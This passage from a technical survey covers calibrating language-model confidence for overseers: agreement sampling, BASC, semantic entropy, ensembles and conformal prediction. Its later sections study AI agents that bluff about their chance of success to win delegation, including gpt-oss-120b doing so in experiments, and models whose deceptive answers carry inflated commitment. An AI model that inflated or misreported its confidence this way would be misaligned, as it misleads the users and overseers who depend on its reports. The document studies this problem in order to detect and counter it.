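because the first condition makes the bracket zero. A higher chance of being right therefore never hurts as long as $f \ge g$ at every confidence. By the second condition, the gap $f - g$ can only grow with confidence, so it is enough to check it near zero.

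For the weighted Brier penalty, the gap at zero confidence is $1 - k$. RLCR uses $k = 1$, which makes this gap exactly zero, and any heavier weight on calibration creates an incentive to give up on some questions. A logarithmic penalty fails at every weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Developers can still use it if they restrict the range of confidence. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, the gap is positive at every confidence above $1/203$, and Tan and colleagues found no hacking with this reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a logarithmic score without any correctness reward, and they avoid the problem because their training never rewards the choice of answer.

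A reward that meets the conditions gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, but its incentive to answer well may be weak. Raising the chance of being right from zero to 10% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness training and only 0.01 under RLCR. With one of the study's safe rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, such improvements add about half as much as under RLCR. On DeepMath, training with the hybrid gave 33% accuracy on easy problems, compared with 53% for correctness training and 51% for RLCR's reward. The weak incentive may explain the lower accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

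Safe rewards also differ in the miscalibration that remains after training. Some penalize a reported confidence that is 0.2 too high more than one that is 0.2 too low, and others do the reverse. In most of the experiments, the models' remaining errors tended to be in the direction the reward penalized less. A developer who would rather an overseer checked too many answers than too few can therefore choose a reward that makes the model slightly underconfident.

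## Combining many samples or models into one confidence score

A temperature or a staircase map converts each raw score to a single new score, so two answers with the same raw score stay tied. Asking the same question repeatedly can separate them. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to its answers to two questions. An engineer asks each question ten more times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. The first answer comes back nine times and the second only four, so the counts rank the first well above the second. This requires ten more generations per question, and it measures only how consistent the model is, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would still score highly.

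### From agreement to confidence

Agreement-based confidence takes four steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. For numbers an exact match is enough. For free text, a second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Take the share of samples that match the answer the overseer will see.
4. On labelled questions, fit a map from that share to the chance of being right.

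The last step matters because a share of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Temperature scaling is a poor choice for this step because when all ten samples agree, the share is 1 and its logit is infinite, so no finite temperature can lower it. Isotonic regression can lower it.

Semantic entropy changes only the third step, measuring how widely the samples spread over all the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, then, in the notation of *HalluScan* (2026),

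$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Ten samples that split 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90, and ten that split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.23. The most common answer has an agreement of 0.6 in both cases, because agreement is the share of samples that give a particular answer. Entropy is a single value for all the samples on a question, so in the first case it is the same whether the overseer is judging the answer that came up six times or the one that came up once, which has an agreement of only 0.1. Agreement is therefore more directly useful to an overseer who has to judge one particular answer.

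### Learning agreement from pairs of answers

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models, which may write a thousand words before each answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method that does the repeated sampling during calibration. It needs no correctness labels, and in use it requires only one answer per question.

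Let $S$ be the chance that a fresh sample matches the model's answer. The engineer draws just two answers per calibration question and records $B = 1$ if they match and $B = 0$ if they don't. One such result says very little about $S$ for that question. But for any score $U$ computed from the first answer,

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U],$$

so the engineer can pool questions with similar scores. If 70 of 100 pairs match among questions with a token probability near 0.9, then the average agreement at that score is about 0.70. Isotonic regression does this pooling across the whole range of scores.

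The simpler variant, BASC-TP, uses the model's token probabilities as $U$. BASC-L first trains a probe, a small classifier on the model's activations, to predict whether a second answer would match. It then fits the staircase on separate questions.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of science and trivia questions, for 36 combinations. For each combination, they used 400 questions for fitting and 600 for testing.

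| Method | Answers per question in use | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC-TP | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC-L, two answers per training question | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC-L, five answers per training question | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same procedure with correctness labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

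BASC cuts the calibration error by more than half without labels, which is impressive, but its Brier scores are less so. The accuracies that Zollo and colleagues report imply a Brier score of 0.170 for a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy on each data set. BASC-TP does only slightly better, though an engineer would need labels to set that constant. Most of the information about individual answers is in the 100 samples, and compressing them into a single answer loses most of it.

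BASC has a lower ECE than the agreement rate it imitates, probably because its scores are coarser. If agreement is too high for some answers and too low for others, a score that groups them together can be right on average, as with the forecaster who always states the base rate.

BASC also comes with a theorem. As the number of calibration questions grows, its calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks to zero, whatever the distribution of the data. Correctness is another matter. With $Z = 1$ for a right answer and $C$ for the reported confidence,

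$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

The theorem controls the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between being right and being consistent, and unlabelled questions don't reduce it, however many are used.

### After a change of language or subject

The theorem also assumes that calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. Zollo and colleagues tested three cases where they don't. They fitted on some of the eight languages in PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, and tested on others. They also used different datasets for fitting and testing, switching between PolyMath and GSM8K, an English set of school mathematics problems, and among the three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives the ECE, using the two-answer version of BASC-L.

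| Test | Token probabilities | BASC-TP | BASC-L | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same set | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics, other set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Science and trivia, same set | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Science and trivia, other set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |

BASC-TP had the lowest average error of the label-free methods on familiar data. After transfer between the mathematics sets, its error tripled and exceeded that of the unadjusted token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the sets. The staircase is vulnerable to this because its step heights are agreement rates from the old set, just as a judge's staircase carries over the old task's share of right answers. One of the nine models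 solved 87% of GSM8K problems but 46% of PolyMath problems, so agreement rates from the first set would probably be far too high for the second.

On the other two shifts, BASC-TP still beat the raw token probabilities, which were so overconfident that even a badly fitting map improved them. BASC-L did better than BASC-TP after every shift, though on mathematics it was only slightly better than the raw probabilities. The agreement rate from 100 samples hardly changed, because nothing in it was fitted on the old data. Drawing new samples for each question takes a lot of compute, but it avoids the transfer problem.

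### Ten matching wrong answers

Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, and it gives that year all ten times it is asked. The agreement between its answers is 1.0 and their semantic entropy is 0, the same scores it would get if it had learned the right year.

Suppose all ten samples agree on each of 100 questions, and 80 of the answers are right while 20 are false beliefs of this kind. A staircase fitted on labelled questions turns the agreement of 1.0 into 0.80, which is calibrated. The overseer still can't find the 20 errors, because every answer has the same score. On a more obscure subject, half of the unanimous answers might be false beliefs, and the overseer would still see 0.80. Drawing more samples per question, even a thousand, would not fix either problem.

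Extra votes lose value even when errors overlap only in part. If the correctness of any two votes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). With $\rho = 0.5$, ten votes count as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. As samples from one model accumulate, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

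Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on 22,267 factual questions. They then took the tuned models' most confident errors, those with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and resampled each ten times. In 68.4% of cases the model repeated the same false answer. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the tuned ones, which is practically chance.

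That last figure doesn't hold for every tuned model. In the BASC experiments, agreement with 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.894 on TriviaQA for five Qwen3 models, all post-trained. Those models reason at length before they answer, which may let their samples differ more when the models are uncertain.

Performance also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the original work on semantic entropy had already excluded confidently wrong answers from what the method targets. The result is therefore roughly consistent with the original description of the method, but an overseer who takes low entropy as a sign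 of truth could be misled.

### Teaching a small model to state its own consistency

A model can be trained to state how reliable its repeated answers are, which avoids having to sample many answers each time it is used. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using a preregistered plan and stopping rule. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

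Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set the target confidence by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Setting these targets requires labels because they count correct answers rather than matching ones. A model that repeats one false answer ten times therefore learns to state 5% confidence, whereas a target based only on agreement would teach it to state 95%.

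The registered plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on falsehoods. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%, and the model learned to state 95% every time. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rule, these results required stopping.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control run with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Cacioli labels this result exploratory, and it comes from a post hoc test on one model with one random seed. The improvement came from a second training run, not a fitted correction, and accuracy fell again, to 49.7%.

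The retrained model almost always gave one of two confidence levels, 95% or 5%. Of the answers it marked 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those it marked 5%, 22.3% were right. It could tell the two groups apart, but both levels were about 18 percentage points too extreme. A fitted map that replaced them with 77% and 22% would correct that on similar questions. A probe fitted on the original model's activations had an AUROC of 0.805 in the planned configuration and did not change the model's answers, so the fitted method did better than the learned one in this experiment.

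### Votes among different models

Different models can share a false belief, just as samples from one model can. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

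Some of the loss comes from giving weak models an equal vote, so shared errors don't explain all of it. The benchmark's other headline figure, that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, is weaker evidence than it looks. If a question has four options, at least one of fifteen independent random guesses will be right 98.7% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap was larger among more accurate models. The errors of a panel of the best available models may therefore be less independent than those of a panel of mediocre ones.

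### Temperature before or after averaging

An ensemble can also average its members' probabilities instead of counting votes, and the engineer then has to decide whether to apply a temperature before or after averaging. Averaging calibrated models can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two models judge a yes-or-no question on independent evidence, each is right 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. Each model correctly reports a probability of 0.80 for its answer. When both favour "yes", the odds multiply to $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the average of their reports is still 0.80.

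A temperature fitted after averaging repairs this:

$$T = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 16} = 0.5.$$

It turns 0.80 into 0.94 and leaves the 0.50 that results from a disagreement where it should be.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020) observed the same effect on CIFAR-100 in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. Single networks had an ECE of 0.098, and averaging them lowered it to 0.059, because the networks were overconfident and averaging reduces confidence. Giving each network its own temperature lowered the single networks' ECE to 0.021, but averaging those well-calibrated networks raised it to 0.132. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave an ECE of 0.034.

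Whether the engineer applies a temperature before or after averaging the models' predictions matters less than whether they fit it to the ensemble as a whole. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference between the two orders as long as the engineer chose one shared temperature to minimize the ensemble's own loss. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, confirmed this on images, graphs, tables and text. The gains were often modest, though, and the shared temperature could make calibration worse for their graph classifier. Fitting after averaging is simpler and never changes the ensemble's top answer.

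### Sets of answers with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction is a wrapper that returns a set of answers instead of a probability for one answer. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For 90% coverage with 99 labelled questions, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each labelled question, compute a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
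2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose misfit is at or below the threshold.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) restates the proof, which is short. If the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, then the right answer's score on the new question is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the right answers' scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets.

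The coverage is an average over questions. A confident false belief can still produce a set that contains only the false answer. The guarantee permits this within the 10% of misses, and it doesn't identify which questions those are.

The rank argument fails without exchangeability, and exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, coverage averaged 0.902 over eight models when calibration and use had the same settings. It averaged 0.639 when the settings differed, and 0.508 with the worst choice of calibration settings.

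For example, suppose the threshold admits to the set any answer with a probability of at least 0.25, and the right answer to a two-option question has 0.30. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling, so the right answer drops to $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) \approx 0.16$ and falls out of the set. Calibrating under all twelve combinations of settings and using the most permissive threshold restored the coverage in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger.

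When the data shift, the damage to coverage varies widely. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was near the 90% target on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% afterwards.

### Buying the guarantee back with outcomes

Gibbs and Candès replace exchangeability with feedback. Their adaptive version adjusts the permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each prediction:

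$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance at one miss for every nine hits. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss.

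Write $m_T$ for the average miss rate over the first $T$ predictions, and let $\alpha_t$ start at the target, which is at most one half. For any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks, Gibbs and Candès's bound then becomes

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

With the same target and step size as before, the right side is 181 divided by $T$. After 1,000 outcomes the bound still allows a miss rate of 28%, and guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,000. Performance can be much better than the bound. In a test on share-price volatility, the standard method failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage.

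The guarantee is weaker than the standard one because it covers only the long-run average. A useless method can meet it by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time. In the COVID-19 study, the adaptive version restored coverage, but its sets were much less informative.

It also needs the right answer after every prediction, as online methods for recalibrating probabilities generally do. Share prices supply that daily, but an overseer who checks only the doubtful answers never learns how many of the accepted ones were wrong, and so can't run the update on them.

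## An agent that gains from being trusted: the Confidence Game

In the tests of fitted corrections so far, the model gained nothing from a high score. A commercial AI agent may gain a lot from one, because its developer earns money when users give it work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a game between a user and an AI agent that knows its chance of success on each task. Any difference between that chance and the agent's report therefore comes from its incentives, not poor calibration.

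### Players, payoffs and timing

For each task in a series, the user can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try. In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1.00 to her, her own effort costs 0.50 and the fee is 0.10. She pays the fee even if the agent fails, so the agent earns 0.10 whenever she delegates and nothing when she doesn't.

A task is either easy for the agent, with a success chance of 0.85, or hard, with a chance of 0.15. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. Whatever its ability, an agent is either honest or strategic. Honest agents always report their true chance of success, and strategic agents report whichever value earns them more. The user doesn't know the agent's ability or whether it is honest, but starts with a belief about each.

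A round goes as follows:

1. The agent learns privately whether the task is easy or hard.
2. It reports a high chance (0.85) or a low one (0.15).
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds. If she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done.
5. She updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability.

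If the agent's chance of success is $p$, delegating is worth $p - 0.10$ to her on average, and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate when $p$ is above 0.60. If she knew the agent was honest, she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

The theory covers two rounds. The agent puts a weight $w$ on the first fee and $1-w$ on the second, so a high $w$ means an impatient agent.

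### Why honest reporting is no equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose that every agent reports honestly and the user believes every report. A strategic agent with a hard task can then earn the fee by reporting 0.85. The user delegates and the agent probably fails, but she takes the failure for one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. She learns nothing about the agent's honesty, because she assumes that all agents report alike, and nothing about its ability, because in this model ability only affects how often a task is easy. The agent therefore gains a fee and loses nothing by bluffing, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

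Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. They assume the user considers only the current task and never delegates just to test the agent. A user who ran such tests would learn more, and bluffing might then hurt the agent more.

### Total, partial and reversed inflation

Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure does damage the agent's reputation, by an amount that depends on her prior beliefs. Suppose she starts with even odds that the agent is honest and even odds that it is able, and expects every strategic agent to report high on everything. After a high report and a failure, her belief that the agent is honest drops from 50% to 13%. She would then put the chance of success after another high report at about 45%, so she stops delegating. If she had started out 90% sure that the agent was honest, she would put that chance at 62% and delegate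 again.

The table gives the equilibrium for a user who delegates only after high reports and initially trusts the agent enough to do so. The thresholds apply to the payoffs above.

| The user's trust after a bluff | What a strategic agent does on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | Always bluffs |
| Survives a success but not a failure | Always bluffs if $w > 0.46$, otherwise sometimes |
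| Does not survive either | Always bluffs if $w > 0.50$, otherwise sometimes |

A bluff earns the first fee for certain and loses the second with probability 0.85, so bluffing yields an expected gain when $w > 0.85(1-w)$, which gives the threshold of 0.46.

Below the threshold, the agent can't always bluff, because the expected loss is too large, and it can't always be honest, for the reason given above. In the simpler form of this equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again, and she forgives a random share of failures (61% when $w = 0.25$). If the agent is more patient, the user forgives more often, but the agent bluffs at the same rate, which depends only on her initial beliefs.

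Reports can also be reversed, with strategic agents calling all their easy tasks hard and some of their hard tasks easy. This pays only if the user takes a low report as the better sign. Let $h$ be her belief that the agent is honest, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of easy and hard tasks that strategic agents report as high. A low report is at least as good a sign as a high one if hard tasks produce high reports at least as often as easy ones:

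$$(1-h)\,b \ge h + (1-h)\,a, \quad\text{or}\quad b - a \ge \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The left side of the second inequality can't exceed 1, so $h$ can't exceed one half. Under-reporting therefore requires a user who thinks honest agents are a minority.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. The prompt included the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success on the current task. They tested 100 combinations of the beliefs and the weight $w$. For each combination, they asked the model about an easy task and a hard task 20 times each, for 4,000 reports in all.

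The model reported a high chance on 56.0% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 combinations, and the highest rate was 90%. A description of the incentives was enough to make it bluff, without any retraining to mislead users.

However, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. At $w = 0.65$, the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, but the model did so 72% of the time. The payoffs it wrote down before each report suggest why. It acted as if the user would delegate after a high report about 68% of the time, when she was certain to, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. Its choices were mostly consistent with these beliefs. When the stated payoffs of the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. A model with more accurate beliefs about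 the user would presumably bluff more.

The prompt also contributed to the bluffing by telling the model that it was a strategic agent and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows that this model will bluff when given the role, but provides little evidence about how often a deployed system would take on the role by itself. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. The model under-reported so rarely that the experiment could not test the prediction about reversed reports.

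### Mathematics questions without stated odds

In a second experiment, the same model had to judge its own chances of correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions. In each pair, the model gave one answer when simply asked for its confidence and the other in the first round of the game.

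| | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from inflated reports. The rest came from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on output length or removed the instruction to reason about the game.

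The loss of discrimination is more troubling for an overseer. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half, and the model stopped using most of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0, and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% for the plain question.

### What a fitted map can recover

Suppose an engineer records many reports and outcomes from strategic agents that bluff as often as this model did, and that half the tasks are easy. High reports then come from easy tasks

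$$\frac{0.983}{0.983 + 0.560} = 64\%$$

of the time, and the agent succeeds after a high report about 60% of the time. After a low report it succeeds about 18% of the time. The fitted map therefore turns 0.85 into 0.60 and 0.15 into 0.18, and on these tasks the result is perfectly calibrated.

The user gains nothing from this correction. Before rounding, the corrected value of a high report is 0.596, just below the 0.60 at which delegation becomes profitable, so she does every task herself. With an honest agent, she would have delegated the easy half of the tasks at a profit of 0.25 each. The map can't restore that profit because a bluff and an honest high report are the same number and so receive the same correction.

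| Reports | Share of "high" reports from easy tasks | Success after "high" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Bluffs on 56% of hard tasks | 64% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Bluffs on 90% of hard tasks | 52% | 52% | 0.53 |

In the last row, the agent's behaviour changes after the fit. The map still turns a high report into 0.60, but the agent now succeeds only 52% of the time. A bluffing rate of 90% is within the range this one model showed when the prompt described a different user or a different weight on the first fee.

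The direction of the change is also predictable. If the engineer had fitted the map when bluffing stood at 50%, it would have converted a high report to 0.61, and the user would have delegated every time she saw one. An agent facing that fixed rule has an incentive to report high on everything. At a bluffing rate of 90%, the user would lose 0.085 on each delegated task, compared with doing it herself. A changed mix of questions, such as a switch between benchmarks, might make a correction too high or too low, but an agent that gains from delegation will always push reports too high.

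The result was similar in the mathematics experiment, which used real questions. A map fitted to the plain answers would turn confidences of 0.90 or more into about 0.87. These high confidences averaged 0.98 in both conditions, but inside the game only 74% of the answers were right, so the corrected confidence would be 13 percentage points too high. Refitting the map on answers from inside the game would fix that average, but could not separate right answers from wrong ones among the 56% that share a confidence of 1.0.

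The engineer also needs outcomes, and the user sees only those of the tasks she delegated. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) studies how this selection affects a decision-maker who corrects estimates by their average past error. In its example, an entrepreneur funds a project if its corrected estimate covers the cost, and she records only the outcomes of funded projects. The estimates are right on average across all projects but too high on average across the funded ones, which were chosen for their high estimates, so she subtracts a correction. She then needs a higher estimate to fund a project, so the estimates in her records rise further, and the correction grows until it settles.

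For example, suppose revenues are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each estimate is equally likely to be exact or pure noise, and each project costs 0.40. The best policy is to fund every project with an estimate above 0.30. The entrepreneur ends up with a correction of 0.13 and funds only projects with estimates above 0.53, however many records she collects.

Her mistake requires both the selective records and a correction that is too simple, since adding one constant can't fit all the estimates. Antler and Bachi find the same pattern when the correction is a multiplier. A temperature is a single multiplier on the logits, so one fitted only on accepted answers might go wrong similarly, though they did not study that case. Such a temperature could make an overseer too cautious, while a strategic agent's bluffs make her too trusting, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

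### The cost to the user

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much users would lose over two rounds from the measured bluffing. They expressed this loss as a share of the gain from delegation, which is how much better a user does with a fully honest agent than by doing everything herself. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68% of this gain.

The paper then compares the naive user with a sophisticated user, who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff and responds as well as possible. The sophisticated user still suffers 71% of the naive user's loss. Bluffing therefore destroys about 48% of the whole gain for everyone. Better-informed users can recover about another 20%, which is the only part a fitted map helps with.

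The average assumes that agents are as honest and able as the user believes. If every agent is strategic, a naive user does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are able. The loss shrinks as more of the agents are able, but it is still 36% of the gain when all of them are. Knowing the bluffing rate can also hurt a user who misjudges the agents' ability. When more than 73% of the agents are able, this sophisticated user does worse than the naive one because she turns away too many agents that would have succeeded.

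The experiment measured only first-round reports, so these figures depend on the theory's prediction that strategic agents report high on everything in the second round. About two thirds of the naive user's loss falls in that round. For less able agents, the calculation also uses the reports of a model that was told it was able. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when told it was less able, so the loss is probably somewhat overstated.

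### Scoring rules for a forecaster with a stake

A proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only if the score is all the forecaster cares about. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that this guarantee can fail when the forecast determines a decision.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain. Suppose she books the hall if the chance is at least 50% and pays the forecaster by the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 40% and says 50% loses only $(0.50 - 0.40)^2 = 0.01$ in expected score. If the booking is worth more to him than that, he lies. The expected loss grows with the square of the gap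 between his report and his belief, so he loses little by telling a small lie, which is enough to change the decision when his belief is near the cut-off.

Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision. When the mayor books the hall, she deducts from the forecaster's pay what the booking is worth to him. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

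The mayor has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she knows each of his payoffs to within $\varepsilon$, he can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by lying. Under the Brier score, he therefore never gains from a lie larger than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which is 0.14 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For an AI agent, an overseer would need to know how much the agent gains from delegation and be able to take that gain away. The user in the Confidence Game can do neither. She pays the fee regardless of the outcome, and only the agent's concern for its reputation deters it from lying.

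Lovén and Tarkoma look for a solution when the overseer can't remove the agent's gain from being trusted. Their agent receives a proper score and also benefits from approval, and the overseer can choose only the approval rule. They prove that the overseer's best rule also makes some agents inflate their reports, as long as approval is not worth too much. But the inflation is predictable, so the overseer can allow for it by raising the threshold for approval.

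Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents whose true chance of success is at least 0.60, and approval is worth 0.04 to an agent in units of the Brier score. She approves any agent that reports at least 0.80. An agent at 0.60 has to inflate its report by 0.20, which adds $0.20^2 = 0.04$ to its expected Brier penalty, so it breaks even. An agent at 0.59 would lose more than approval is worth, so it reports honestly. Agents between 0.60 and 0.80 all report exactly 0.80, so the reports are miscalibrated, but the overseer still approves exactly the agents she wants.

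The method fails if approval is worth more than $(1 - 0.60)^2 = 0.16$, because an agent below 0.60 could then gain by reporting 1. It also fails if the overseer misjudges that value. For example, if approval is really worth 0.09, a bar at 0.80 lets through every agent above 0.50. A developer may know the fee an agent earns but still have little idea what delegation is worth to a language model whose habits come from training on user approval.

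### A penalty for miscalibration

Another option is to penalize an agent for the gap between its claims and the results. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, analyse a seller who reports probabilities to a buyer and receives a penalty that grows with this gap. They have in mind companies such as the property site Redfin, whose "hot home" label meant that a house had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed 2,150 such homes in and around Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

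With no penalty, the buyer has no reason to believe the seller. With a small penalty, in the equilibrium that is best for the seller, the seller makes more extreme claims and the buyer acts on them only some of the time, both of which make lying less tempting. With a large penalty, the seller's claims are calibrated.

Calibrated reports can still leave out most of what the agent knows. In the earlier example, the user has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. An agent facing a heavy penalty for miscalibration could report 0.60 for all the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, and 0.15 for the rest. Tasks with a report of 0.60 then succeed 60% of the time, and the others 15% of the time, so the agent incurs no penalty. But at a 60% chance of success, delegating a task is worth exactly as much to the user as doing it herself. If she delegates when the two options are equal, the agent collects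 its fee on 78% of the tasks and she gains nothing.

The fitted map produced almost the same numbers from the language model's bluffs. A strict penalty and a good fit both bring the calibration error to zero, but neither makes the agent reveal which tasks are easy. For a penalty to do that, the overseer would also have to reward discrimination, for example with a proper score large enough to outweigh the fee.

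### Reported belief and commitment in deceptive answers

An overseer can also ask the model for its confidence in a setting where the answer brings it no advantage. In the mathematics experiment, the same model's confidence was better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, when the question was asked plainly. This may work as long as the incentive is only in the prompt. If training on user approval has made a model overstate its confidence in general, asking in a new conversation won't remove the overstatement.

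*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on three open models. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct (its reported belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment). The two ratings should roughly agree for honest answers. When the models answered deceptively, they reported more commitment than belief. Instructing one of them, Qwen3-32B, to answer falsely lowered its reported belief by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

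Commitment was easy to raise without a matching rise in reported belief. Instructions to be persuasive could do it, and so could fine-tuning on unethical answers. When people compared two deceptive answers, 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. An overseer who asks a model only how confident it is may get its commitment, its belief, or a mixture of the two.

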